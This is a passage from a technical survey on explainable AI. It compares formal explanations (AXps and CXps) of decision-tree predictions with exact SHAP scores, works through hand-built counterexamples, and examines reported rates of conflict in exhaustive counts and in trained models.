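| mnist49 (handwritten 4s and 9s) | 268 | 7,392,384 | about 716 trillion | 61 | 106 |

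The number of CXps is always small enough for a program to print in an instant, while the number of AXps ranges from a handful to far more than any computer could store. On a data set about loans, the median instance had about 459 trillion AXps and 157 CXps. The median counting time was at most one second on 87 of the 90 data sets. On the other three, some instances exceeded the 100-second limit.

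Individual AXps were short, with a median size of 6 features on compas and 22 on mnist49. The AXps found by dropping features were usually as small as possible or nearly so. The counts are large because there are many ways to choose a short set. One handwritten digit had 19,115,685 AXps, with 6 necessary features and 94 relevant ones, so 88 features appear in some AXps but not others. Two AXps for the same image can have little in common, so a test that used one as its gold set could penalise a method for returning another that is equally correct. A fairer test would check whether the returned set is sufficient and minimal, which takes polynomial time on a tree however many AXps there are.

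The counts also depend on how the experiment defined a feature. The training algorithm turned numerical columns into yes/no questions, and the trees for the "adult" data had almost 3,000 of these questions on average. Many concern the same column, such as whether someone is under 30 and whether they are under 40. Audemard and colleagues treat every combination of answers as a possible input, including "under 30 but not under 40". A set of features can therefore fail the test for sufficiency because of an input that could never occur, and the AXps then have to include extra features to rule that input out. Izza and colleagues instead compare the allowed ranges of the original columns, which could give a different list of AXps for the same tree.

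## Hand-built tables and trees that separate two notions of importance

A feature might count as important because it is relevant, or because its exact SHAP score is far from zero. Complete lists of explanations and exact scores make it possible to compare these notions on the same prediction. In the running example, the two notions disagree only mildly at (1,0,1), where feature 3 is irrelevant but has a score of 1/8, the smallest of the three. Researchers have built other examples by hand in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score, or the only relevant feature gets a score of exactly zero.

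### A tree whose irrelevant feature has the largest score

Marques-Silva and Huang analyse a tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ equals 1. Three of the sixteen inputs meet this condition: (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). The instance to explain is (0,0,0,0), which has output 0.

If $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of $x_1$, so {2,3,4} is a sufficient set. Changing any one of these features to 1 changes the output to 1, so {2}, {3} and {4} are CXps. An AXp must contain a feature from every CXp, so {2,3,4} is the only AXp and feature 1 is irrelevant.

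The score of feature 1 depends on how much fixing $x_1 = 0$ changes the average output. With four features, a change has weight 1/4 if feature 1 comes first or last, and weight 1/12 for each set of one or two features that might come before it.

| Features already fixed | Average before | Average after fixing $x_1 = 0$ | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/64 |
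| {2}, {3} or {4} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each | 1/48 each |
| {2,3}, {2,4} or {3,4} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each | 1/48 each |
| {2,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average doubles in every row but the last, because fixing $x_1 = 0$ discards half of the inputs and all of the discarded ones have output 0. The contributions add up to

$$\mathrm{Sv}(1) = \frac{3}{64} + \frac{6}{48} = \frac{11}{64} \approx 0.1719.$$

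The other three scores follow from the score of feature 1, because all four must add up to −3/16, the output minus the average output. Features 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so they each score −23/192, or about −0.1198. The irrelevant feature therefore has a larger score in absolute value than any of the three features that guarantee the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate the objection that the signs of the scores explain this result, since feature 1 has a positive score and the others have negative ones. They reject it because feature 1 plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. That is true, but the sign is still informative. If $x_1$ were 1, the output would be 0 for all values of the other features, so the output can differ from 0 only when $x_1 = 0$. From the signs, a reader would correctly conclude that $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ hold the output at 0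 and that $x_1$ does not. Ranking the features by the size of their scores would instead lead the reader to try changing $x_1$ first, which has no effect on the output.

### A table whose only relevant feature scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, leave the outputs of a small table open and then choose them to produce the scores they want. Their simplest table has two yes/no features:

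| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $\gamma$ |
| 0 | 1 | $\beta$ |
| 1 | 0 | $\alpha$ |
| 1 | 1 | $\alpha$ |

The instance is (1,1), with output $\alpha$, and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ differ from $\alpha$. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output $\alpha$, and setting $x_1$ to 0 always changes it. {1} is therefore the only AXp and the only CXp, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

The average output is $(2\alpha+\beta+\gamma)/4$ with nothing fixed and $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ with only feature 2 fixed. Once feature 1 is fixed it is $\alpha$. Each of the two orders has probability 1/2, so

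$$\mathrm{Sv}(1) = \frac12\left(\alpha - \frac{2\alpha+\beta+\gamma}{4}\right) + \frac12\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right) = \frac{4\alpha - 3\beta - \gamma}{8},$$

$$\mathrm{Sv}(2) = \frac12\left(\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} - \frac{2\alpha+\beta+\gamma}{4}\right) + \frac12\,(\alpha - \alpha) = \frac{\beta-\gamma}{8}.$$

The relevant feature scores zero when $\alpha = (3\beta+\gamma)/4$, and the irrelevant one has a non-zero score as long as $\beta \neq \gamma$. These two conditions are enough because they place $\alpha$ strictly between $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so it differs from both. Huang and Marques-Silva choose $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, which gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1/2.

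There are infinitely many such tables, because any $\gamma$ and any non-zero $d$ give one when $\beta = \gamma + 4d$ and $\alpha = \gamma + 3d$. Feature 1 then scores 0 and feature 2 scores $d/2$, which can be arbitrarily large. The regression example in Létoffé and colleagues, with outputs −1/2, 3/2 and 1, belongs to this family with $\gamma = -1/2$ and $d = 1/2$. The same researchers have also extended the construction to continuous models.

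In a larger table from the journal version of Marques-Silva and Huang, a hypothetical college predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The features are whether the student is an honours student, whether the household is urban, and whether the subject is humanities, arts or sciences. The prediction is 1 for every honours student and 0 for most others. Two versions of the classifier differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not honours students. The scores below are for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences.

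| Prediction for other arts students (non-urban, urban) | Score of honours | Score of urban household | Score of sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

Both versions predict 1 for this student, and in both the only AXp is honours status. Yet the most important feature by score is the subject in one version and honours status in the other. This change can be traced to the average prediction over all inputs, although Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason for it "inscrutable". The average is about 1.42 in one version and 0.92 in the other, so the same prediction of 1 is below average in the first and above average in the second. It is still odd that an explanation of a science student's prediction should depend so heavily on arts students.

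### How a relevant feature can cancel itself out

All these examples work the same way. Once a set of features is sufficient, fixing another feature never changes the average prediction, so every nonzero contribution to a score comes from a set that does not yet determine the prediction.

Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set of features into one that guarantees the prediction, so its whole score comes from changes in the average output between sets that leave the prediction open. In the four-feature tree, adding feature 1 changes the average for seven of the eight possible sets of other features. The exception is the AXp, which already guarantees the prediction.

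A relevant feature does complete at least one set, but its contributions can cancel. In the two-feature table with outputs 3, 4 and 0, the average output is 2.5 with neither feature fixed and 3.5 with $x_2 = 1$ fixed. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ changes the average to 3 in both cases, a change of +1/2 in the first and −1/2 in the second. The score of $x_1$ is the mean of these two changes, which is 0.

Cancellation also occurs with yes/no outputs. In the running example at (1,1,1), feature 1 belongs to the AXp {1,2}, but Huang and Marques-Silva find that its score is 0. Fixing feature 1 raises the average from 3/4 to 1 if feature 2 is already fixed, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if feature 3 is already fixed. These two changes have equal weights, so they cancel, and the other changes are zero.

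### The case for relevance as the standard

To argue that irrelevant features should score zero, the critics read every AXp as an if-then rule with no superfluous condition. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, observe that an irrelevant feature occurs in none of these rules. Any sufficient set that includes such a feature remains sufficient without it, so they appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that work equally well.

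The result for irrelevant features with high scores holds even if only the AXps with the fewest features count as explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a feature which appears in no AXp cannot appear in a smallest one, so every irrelevant feature stays irrelevant. This argument doesn't extend to relevant features that score zero, because the stricter definition can make a relevant feature irrelevant.

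The critics also appeal to adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the original one that receive a different class. For discrete features, Huang and Marques-Silva measure closeness by the Hamming distance, the number of features that differ. They prove that if an adversarial example changes an irrelevant feature, then another one changes only some of the same features and leaves the irrelevant feature alone. A minimal adversarial example therefore never changes an irrelevant feature. At (0,0,0,0) in the four-feature tree, changing $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ is enough to alter the output, and changing $x_1$ as well would turn it back to 0.

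This illustrates the point vividly but adds little independent support. The features that a minimal adversarial example changes are by definition a CXp, and a feature is relevant exactly when some CXp includes it. Anyone who doubts that relevance is the right standard for a score will have the same doubt about minimal adversarial examples.

Huang and Marques-Silva examine a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, which has nine features. For one patient, the AXps are {2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {1,5,6,7}. Feature 5, the zone where the patient lives, is relevant but has a score of 0. The minimal hitting sets of these AXps are {1,2}, {2,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,6} and {2,3,4,7}. Changing the zone can therefore help to change the prediction only if features 2, 3 and 4 change too, while changing features 1 and 2 is enough on its own. A score of zero seems much less alarming here than in the two-feature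 table, where the feature with that score determines the output by itself.

### The case for the average as the standard

The defence of SHAP is that its scores are defined to divide up the difference between the output and the average output, not to list the conditions that guarantee the output. In the four-feature tree this difference is −3/16. Suppose someone learns the feature values of (0,0,0,0) in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The expected output goes from 3/16 to 3/8, then to 1/2, stays at 1/2, and falls to 0. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ doubles the expected output, so anyone betting on the output at that point would be right to take it into account.

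Nor do the examples violate the conditions that single out the Shapley value. The condition closest to the critics' demand is the zero axiom, which covers only features that change the worth of no set at all:

$$\phi(S \cup \{i\}) = \phi(S)\ \text{for every } S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Sv}(i) = 0.$$

An irrelevant feature is guaranteed to satisfy this equality only when $S$ is sufficient. Feature 1 in the tree changes the average of seven sets, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

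The critics have a fair complaint about how advocates of the method have described it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with "no influence" on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva note that they never defined "influence" formally, and argue that the counterexamples refute the claim under any ordinary meaning of the word. The claim is true if influence means changing the average output for some set of features, but a user could easily take it to mean helping to guarantee or change the prediction being explained, and in that sense the claim is false.

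Huang and Marques-Silva also discuss the suggestion that relevance and SHAP scores are different measures. They reply that it would "mystify" them if scores like those in their tables had some meaning that didn't mislead people. In the tree, the score does have such a meaning, which is that $x_1 = 0$ counts in favour of output 1, although the output is 0. Something similar happens in the meningitis tree for another patient, whose output is 1 and whose AXps are {1,4} and {1,5}. Features 4 and 5 each score 0.0449, while feature 2, the absence of a rash of small spots called petechiae, is irrelevant and scores −0.1428. In this tree the presence of petechiae is enough to guarantee output 1, so learning that the patient has none lowers the expected output, even though other features guarantee output 1. An AXp leaves out this evidence against the prediction, which a doctor may well want to know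 about.

The critics have a stronger case with the two-feature table. The feature $x_1$ gets a score of 0 because $x_1 = 1$ raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. But the user sees only the score, and 0 is a poor summary of a feature that fixes the output by itself.

No scoring formula can always meet two requirements: that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output, and that exactly the irrelevant features score zero. In the two-feature table with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, the output at (1,1) and the average output are both 2, so the scores must add up to 0. If the irrelevant feature scores 0, the relevant feature must also score 0, which breaks the second requirement. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps Shapley values but redefines the SHAP score by replacing the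 average output with a test of sufficiency.

The dispute is partly about the word "misleading". Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless they are zero for every irrelevant feature and no others. By this definition, the four-feature tree proves that SHAP scores can be misleading. Whether they mislead a user depends on what the user thinks a score means.

Some researchers defend SHAP by its track record. Létoffé and colleagues quote work that acknowledges the criticism but continues to rely on SHAP for its "demonstrated effectiveness", pointing to discoveries in science, engineering and business and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want the main conclusions that rest on SHAP to be reassessed. Citations are weak evidence. Discoveries that other methods later confirmed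 would be stronger evidence, but they would show only that the scores are useful on average, and the scores could still be seriously wrong for particular predictions.

### Objections about the construction of the examples

One objection to the way the examples are built is that they treat class labels as quantities. A classifier's classes may be only names, and averaging names makes no sense. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three yes/no features that shows the problem clearly. The class is 1 if $x_1 = 1$. Otherwise it is the number of the last feature that equals 1, or 0 if there is none. At (1,0,0) the only relevant feature scores −0.042, and the irrelevant features 2 and 3 score −0.167 and −0.292. All three scores are negative, so their signs don't distinguish the relevant feature from the irrelevant ones. But class 3 only means that feature 3 was the last one equal to 1, not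 that anything is three times as large as in class 1.

One can remove the conflict in this example by replacing the label with a quantity that is 1 when the classifier gives the predicted class and 0 otherwise. That quantity depends only on $x_1$, so feature 1 scores 1/2 and the others score 0. The same change gives the same result in the two-feature table and for the honours student.

The objection therefore has some force. Marques-Silva and Huang themselves give two reasons why the scores are misleading: they are calculated from class values, and every set of features contributes to them. Yes/no outputs rule out the most extreme result. If a single feature guarantees the prediction, fixing it always moves the average to the predicted value, which is 0 or 1. All its contributions then have the same sign and cannot cancel. Marques-Silva and Huang also report that no classifier with four yes/no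 features and a yes/no output gives a score of zero to every relevant feature and a non-zero score to every irrelevant one.

Less extreme conflicts remain despite the objection about labels. The four-feature tree has yes/no outputs, and scoring "the output is 0" instead of "the output is 1" would only reverse the signs. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives another such table, where the output is 1 for (0,1,1,1), (1,0,1,0) and the four inputs with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. At (0,0,1,1) the output is 0 and the AXps are {1,2} and {2,4}. Feature 4 is relevant but scores 0, because its changes to the average of +1/8, −1/8, +1/4 and −1/4 have equal weights and cancel. Feature 3 is irrelevant but scores 1/12. The objection also doesn't apply to regression models, since their outputs are real quantities. The number of a student's activities is also a real quantity, even if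 the example treats it as a class.

Another objection is that the critics' calculations give every input equal weight, whereas real inputs are not equally common. This affects the ranking in the tree. Let $p$ be the probability that $x_1 = 0$, with the other features even and all four independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Sv}(1) = \frac{11}{32}(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{Sv}(2) = \mathrm{Sv}(3) = \mathrm{Sv}(4) = -\frac{11+p}{96}.$$

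Feature 1 has the largest score in size only when $p$ is below 11/17, or about 65 per cent. If $x_1 = 0$ in nine inputs out of ten, its score drops to 0.034 and it comes last. But the score reaches zero only when $x_1$ is never 1. In the two-feature table, the critics can also adjust the outputs to suit the distribution. If the features are independent and $x_2 = 1$ has probability $r$, the relevant feature scores zero when

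$$\alpha = \frac{(1+r)\beta + (1-r)\gamma}{2},$$

and with $\beta \neq \gamma$ the irrelevant feature still has a non-zero score, unless $x_1 = 1$ or $x_2 = 1$ is certain. A different distribution can thus rescue a particular ranking, but it cannot rule out such examples in general.

Other versions of the score use a reference input, called a baseline, instead of averaging over inputs. Each feature that is not fixed takes its value from the baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva say that their initial experiments found even more conflicts when they used baselines, though they give no figures. The four-feature tree shows how the result can get worse. With baseline (1,1,1,1), feature 1, which is irrelevant, scores 1/4 and the others score −1/12 each, so its score is three times as large in magnitude as theirs. With any baseline where $x_1 = 0$, however, feature 1 scores 0, because fixing it changes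 nothing.

The last objection is that some rows of a table may describe inputs that could never occur. Suppose that (0,1) is impossible in the two-feature table with outputs 3, 4 and 0. Then $x_2 = 1$ guarantees output 3, because (1,1) is the only possible input with that value. Feature 2 becomes relevant, the AXps are {1} and {2}, and with equal weight on the three remaining inputs both features score 1/2. The conflict came entirely from the removed row. Relevance is as sensitive to impossible inputs as the scores are, so a fair comparison has to exclude them from both calculations. The objection applies to trees with overlapping yes/no questions about one column, like those of Audemard and colleagues, but not to the student example, where honours status, household and subject can occur in any combination.

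## How often the two notions conflict

The hand-built examples prove that relevance and exact SHAP scores can conflict, but they don't show how often, because a determined search will find even a rare conflict. Researchers have measured the frequency by checking every possible function of four yes/no features and by examining trees and decision diagrams that other people published or that a program built from data.

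### Every function of four yes/no features

Huang and Marques-Silva wrote a program that goes through all 65,536 functions of four yes/no features. It treats each of a function's 16 inputs as an instance, finds the relevant features, computes the four exact scores under the uniform distribution and records any conflict. Marques-Silva and Huang later extended the list of conflicts from four to seven and left out the two constant functions, which give the same output for every input. That leaves 65,534 functions and 1,048,544 instances.

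In the results below, one feature "outranks" another if its score is further from zero, whatever the sign.

| Conflict at an instance | Total recorded | Functions with at least one | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 781,696 | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 105,184 | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 43,008 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
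| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 5,728 | 2,592 | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1,664 | 1,248 | 1.90% |
| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores of the same sign | 109,632 | 36,064 | 55.03% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign | 11,776 | 7,632 | 11.65% |

The rows overlap, so their counts can't be added. The conflict in the top row is the mildest and occurs in nearly all functions. The 214 exceptions include the function that outputs $x_1$ and the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of features equal 1. In the second function, changing any single feature changes the output, and every feature is relevant at every instance.

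The last two rows concern the defence that readers can use the signs of the scores to identify which features support the prediction. When an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, the two scores have the same sign in only about one in nine cases. The signs differ in the rest, including the four-feature tree from the previous section. The signs are still not a dependable guide, because an irrelevant feature shares its sign with some relevant feature about as often as it outranks one.

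### Shares of functions and shares of instances

The last column of the table includes a function if the conflict occurs at any of its 16 instances, so the shares there are much higher than the shares of instances. An irrelevant feature outranks all the others in 1.90 per cent of functions, but this happens at only 1,664 instances, or 0.16 per cent of the total. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.72 per cent of functions but at about 10 per cent of instances.

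The gap between the share of functions with a conflict and the share of instances with one would widen with more features. A function of ten yes/no features has 1,024 instances. If each instance had an independent 1 per cent chance of a conflict, practically every function would have at least one. The share of functions is useful to someone who wants a guarantee for a whole model, while someone reading the explanation of one prediction needs the share of instances.

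The largest total in the table, 781,696 conflicts, must be a count of features, because only 585,472 instances have an irrelevant feature. An instance with two conflicting features is counted twice. There are 816,384 irrelevant features across all instances, so about 96 per cent of them have a non-zero score. The outranking conflict can occur only in instances with an irrelevant feature, and it occurs in about 18 per cent of those, a higher share than among all instances.

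Anyone can check such totals by hand, because with four features the score has a short formula. Let $n_k$ be the number of sets of $k$ features that change the output when all $k$ values are flipped, and let $d_k(i)$ be the number of those sets that include feature $i$. At an instance with output 0,

$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \frac{11n_1 + 5n_2 + 3n_3 - 3n_4 - 56\,d_1(i) - 16\,d_2(i) - 8\,d_3(i)}{192},$$

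and at an instance with output 1 the sign is reversed. In the four-feature tree at (0,0,0,0), flipping feature 2, 3 or 4 alone changes the output, and no larger flip does. So $n_1 = 3$ and the other counts are 0. Feature 1 scores 33/192 = 11/64 and the others score (33 − 56)/192 = −23/192, as before.

The formula reproduces both the count of 781,696 irrelevant features with non-zero scores and the count of 1,664 cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks all the others. In all 1,664 cases, as in that tree, each of the other three features can change the output by itself. Among functions of four features, this conflict therefore has a single, fairly special cause.

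However, the table's total of 43,008 relevant features that score zero is too low. Counting the patterns for which the formula gives zero yields 67,712 such features, spread over 57,728 instances (5.5 per cent of the total).

Two other totals, 105,184 and 5,728, fail a simpler test because they are not multiples of 64. Swapping 0 and 1 in any feature, or in the output, turns each conflict into another of the same kind, so conflicts come in groups of 32. (This symmetry is also why Marques-Silva and Huang found them evenly divided between predictions of 0 and 1.) When the instance has both relevant and irrelevant features, renumbering the features enlarges each group to a multiple of 64.

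Rounding is the likely cause. If a program stores 1/12 as a rounded number, a sum that should be exactly zero can come out slightly different, and two scores that should tie can be unequal. The totals that depend on exact zeros or ties are therefore approximate, and 11.90 per cent is probably an underestimate.

### Why the exhaustive count stops so early

With $m$ features there are $2^{2^m}$ functions, each with $2^m$ instances. Five features give about 4.3 billion functions and 137 billion instances. Because of the symmetry between 0 and 1, it is enough to examine the input of all zeros for the functions that output 0 there. That leaves $2^{15}$ = 32,768 cases for four features, about 2.1 billion for five, and about 9 billion billion for six. An ordinary computer could manage the five-feature cases, but not the six-feature ones. Huang and Marques-Silva report similar conflicts in functions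 with more variables, but they examined only a fraction of those functions.

This leaves open whether the conflicts occur only in tiny functions. Huang and Marques-Silva addressed the question by constructing examples of every size. To obtain an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, they start with two different functions, chosen so that the second outputs 1 whenever the first does. They then add a new feature that selects the first function's output when it is 0 and the second's when it is 1.

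When the new feature is 1 and both functions output 0, setting the new feature to 0 never helps change the output to 1, because the first function outputs 1 on fewer inputs. The new feature is therefore irrelevant, but its score is still positive because fixing it at 1 selects the function with the higher average output.

The construction works for three or more features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) restates this result. It also gives a result for relevant features that score zero, which holds for every odd number of features from three up.

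These proofs give very little information about how often the conflicts occur. Huang and Marques-Silva derive lower bounds on the number of functions with each conflict and call them "fairly loose". With four features, their bound guarantees one function in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, whereas the exhaustive count is 40,448. With ten features, the bound for irrelevant features with non-zero scores is roughly $2^{512}$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible functions, a vanishingly small share. They leave the distribution to future work.

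### Why a random function is a poor model of a learned one

The exhaustive count gives every function equal weight, which is equivalent to choosing each row's output by coin toss. People do not use classifiers like that, because a useful classifier gives similar inputs the same class much of the time. Otherwise there would be nothing to learn from examples.

The difference matters for this question because coin-toss functions with many features have hardly any irrelevant ones. Flipping a given feature alone changes the output with probability 1/2, which already makes the feature relevant. If it does not, the feature is still relevant when flipping it together with some other feature changes the output and flipping that other feature alone does not. Each of the other $m-1$ features fails to provide such a pair with probability 3/4, so

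$$P(\text{feature } i \text{ is irrelevant}) \le \frac12\left(\frac34\right)^{m-1}.$$

For 20 features this is about 0.2 per cent, so at most about 4 per cent of instances have any irrelevant feature. Trained trees are quite different. One of the handwritten digits that Audemard and colleagues examined had 94 relevant features, while the trees in that set used 268 features on average. Even if someone could carry out an exhaustive count for 20 features, they would find few instances where an irrelevant feature could outrank a relevant one, and they would learn almost nothing about trees like these.

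### Two published trees

Huang and Marques-Silva therefore turned to other people's models. One is the previous section's tree for diagnosing meningitis, which they adapted from a 2020 paper by Lelis, Guzmán and Belmonte. The other comes from Zhou's textbook *Machine Learning* and classifies watermelons as ripe or unripe by their texture, root, colour, surface, sound and umbilicus (the hollow at the end of the fruit).

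Both trees are small enough to test on every possible input. The meningitis tree has eight features with two values and one with three, which gives 768 inputs. The watermelon tree has five features with three values and one with two, which gives 486. For each input, the researchers listed all the AXps, computed the exact scores and checked whether an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. This happened for 151 of the 768 patients (19.7 per cent) and 82 of the 486 watermelons (16.9 per cent). Relevant features with a score of zero were much rarer. The researchers describe two patients with such a feature, who differ only in gender and in whether they are in a coma.

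Huang and Marques-Silva say they chose the two trees partly because the trees show conflicts of this kind, so these percentages are not estimates for published trees in general. They are not percentages of real patients either, since half of the 768 inputs describe someone in a coma, and the same proportion describe someone with petechiae. A realistic distribution of patients would change both the scores and how much each conflict counts toward the total.

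### Decision diagrams built from benchmark data

The same paper covers five decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can merge. In the ordered kind used here, every path tests the features in the same order. The data came from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection of data sets for comparing learning methods. One data set contains car ratings, three are artificial exercises known as the Monk's problems, and one concerns patients recovering from surgery.

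For each data set, the researchers selected rows that did not contradict one another, meaning no two had the same feature values but different classes. They built a diagram from those rows with a public software package. They tested 200 randomly chosen instances per diagram, except for the surgical patients, where they had kept 66 of 88 rows and tested all 66.

| Data set | Features | Possible inputs | Instances tested | An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Share |
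|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 1,728 | 200 | 23 | 11.5% |
| Monk's problem 1 | 6 | 432 | 200 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Monk's problem 2 | 6 | 432 | 200 | 64 | 32.0% |
| Monk's problem 3 | 6 | 432 | 200 | 64 | 32.0% |
| Postoperative patients | 8 | 4,860 | 66 | 22 | 33.3% |

With a sample of 200, the margin of error is roughly 4 to 7 percentage points either way. The difference between car and the last two Monk's problems is therefore real, but the difference between the first Monk's problem and the other two may not be.

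The result for the surgical patients needs more caution than its sample size suggests. The diagram comes from 66 rows, but the scores average its output over all 4,860 possible inputs. More than 98 per cent of each overall average therefore comes from combinations of values that none of these patients had. Filling in the outputs for those combinations differently could change both the scores and the AXps. The objection about averaging class labels applies to the car data, which have four classes, but car has the lowest rate of the five.

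### Trees trained on six benchmark data sets

In their earlier paper, Huang and Marques-Silva trained trees on six more data sets from the same collection, all with yes/no features and two classes. They used Orange, a general-purpose data-mining package, and required that no path test the same feature twice. They then converted each tree to a d-DNNF circuit, which allows exact scores to be computed in polynomial time, and tested every possible input.

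| Data set | Features | Instances | Irrelevant features with a non-zero score | Instances where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Share of instances | Share with an irrelevant feature near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 96 | 16 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 118 | 38 | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 512 | 2,336 | 290 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 2,256 | 288 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
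| mofn_3_7_10 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,872 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,461 | 331 | 32.3% | 0.0% |

A feature counts as "near the top" if it ranks in the top two for data sets with six features, or in the top three for the others, and at least one relevant feature ranks lower.

The fourth column again counts features, since the corral row has 96 conflicts but only 64 instances. The fifth column counts instances. Huang and Marques-Silva divide the fifth by the fourth and conclude that for most of the trees, more than 10 per cent of the non-zero scores for irrelevant features lead to a wrong ranking. That percentage has no clear meaning, because one instance can add several features to the denominator but only one case to the numerator. The share of instances is the figure to use.

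The conflicts counted in that share vary widely in how much harm they might do. mux6 has the highest rate, but no irrelevant feature reaches its top two, so a user who reads only the two highest-ranked features would never see one of these conflicts. In xd6 the rate is slightly lower, but the consequences are worse because an irrelevant feature is among the top three at nearly half of the instances. At 25.8 per cent of them, irrelevant features make up most of the top three.

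One xd6 instance illustrates such a ranking. The nine features in this data set form three groups of three, and the class is 1 when all the features in at least one group equal 1. The output for (0,0,0,1,0,1,0,0,0) is 0. Feature 5 ranks first, which is reasonable because changing it to 1 would complete the middle group. Features 6 and 4 rank second and third, but they already equal 1 and are irrelevant, so someone trying to change the output would waste time on them.

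The other six features are all relevant and rank below these two. Their low rank is easier to defend, because changing the output through the first or last group requires changing all three of its features, so each of the six has little effect alone. Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it does not distinguish them from feature 5, although feature 5 belongs to every AXp and each of the six belongs to only a third of them. A count of conflicts gives the same weight to a low rank for one of these six features as to a low rank for a feature that could change the output by itself.

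The parity5+5 result has a different source. The class in these data depends on whether an odd or even number of five particular features equal 1, and the other five features are noise. The trained tree uses all ten features, so it has not learned this rule properly. If it had learned the rule exactly, the five real features would have equal scores at every instance, the noise features would score zero, and there would be no conflict. The 32.3 per cent figure therefore reflects the tree's imperfect learning. It is still a fair test of the scores, because an explanation should describe the model as it is, including its mistakes.

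No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six trees. Exact cancellation seems to be rare in models built from data and to happen by chance, as it did in the meningitis tree.

### Comparing the exhaustive count with the built models

The exhaustive count includes every function of four features, even those on which relevance and the scores agree perfectly, so its examples were not picked to show conflict. Almost all of these functions, though, are of no practical interest. The trees and diagrams are closer to what people use, but there are only thirteen of them, the researchers picked two for their conflicts, and all are far smaller than most models in use.

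An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one at about 10 per cent of instances in the exhaustive count and at more than 10 per cent in twelve of the thirteen models. The models have more features, which alone can raise the rate, so this difference does not show that learning from data makes conflicts more common. An instance counts as a conflict if even one pair of a relevant and an irrelevant feature is in the wrong order, and it has at most four such pairs with four features but can have twenty with nine. Separating the two effects would require reporting the share of pairs in the wrong order, or comparing trained trees with random functions of the same size that have as many irrelevant features.

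Huang and Marques-Silva do not think that their case depends on how often the conflict occurs. When asked for larger, more practical examples, they reply that a sound theory cannot have even one counterexample, and that computing exact scores for complex classifiers is infeasible anyway. One counterexample does refute the claim that the scores always respect relevance, and a two-feature table would have been enough. But it does not show how often a user will be misled, which depends on the model, the inputs that occur in practice and how far down the ranking the user reads. They suggest that defenders of the scores identify families of classifiers for which the scores are guaranteed not to mislead, which they describe as an open research topic.

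## LIME, Anchors and SHAP checked against exact answers

The conflicts counted so far concern exact SHAP scores, which hardly anyone computes for a real model. People usually run the SHAP tool, LIME or Anchors instead. Such a program can fail to compute the quantity its designers defined, or can compute it correctly when the user needed a different one. Comparing the program's output with exact scores tests for the first problem, while the hand-built tables address the second.

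### The SHAP tool against exact scores

In early 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva compared scores from the public version of the SHAP tool with exact scores, using the six trees they had trained on benchmark data. They computed both sets of scores for all 3,200 possible inputs.

To make the comparison fair, they gave the tool a uniform sample of each classifier's possible inputs. The tool averages over whatever data the user supplies, normally the training data, in which some combinations of values are common and others never occur. With training data, its scores could have differed from the exact scores even if the tool worked correctly.

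The tool's scores never equalled the exact ones. An estimate can be slightly off and still be useful, so the researchers compared the order of the features instead. They counted a pair of features as wrong if the tool ranked them in the opposite order to the exact scores. Each of the last four columns gives the number of instances with at most as many wrong pairs as the column's heading shows.

| Data set | Pairs of features | Instances | No wrong pair | At most 4 | At most 8 | At most 12 |
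|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 15 | 64 | 0 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| mux6 | 15 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| xd6 | 36 | 512 | 0 | 64 | 297 | 434 |
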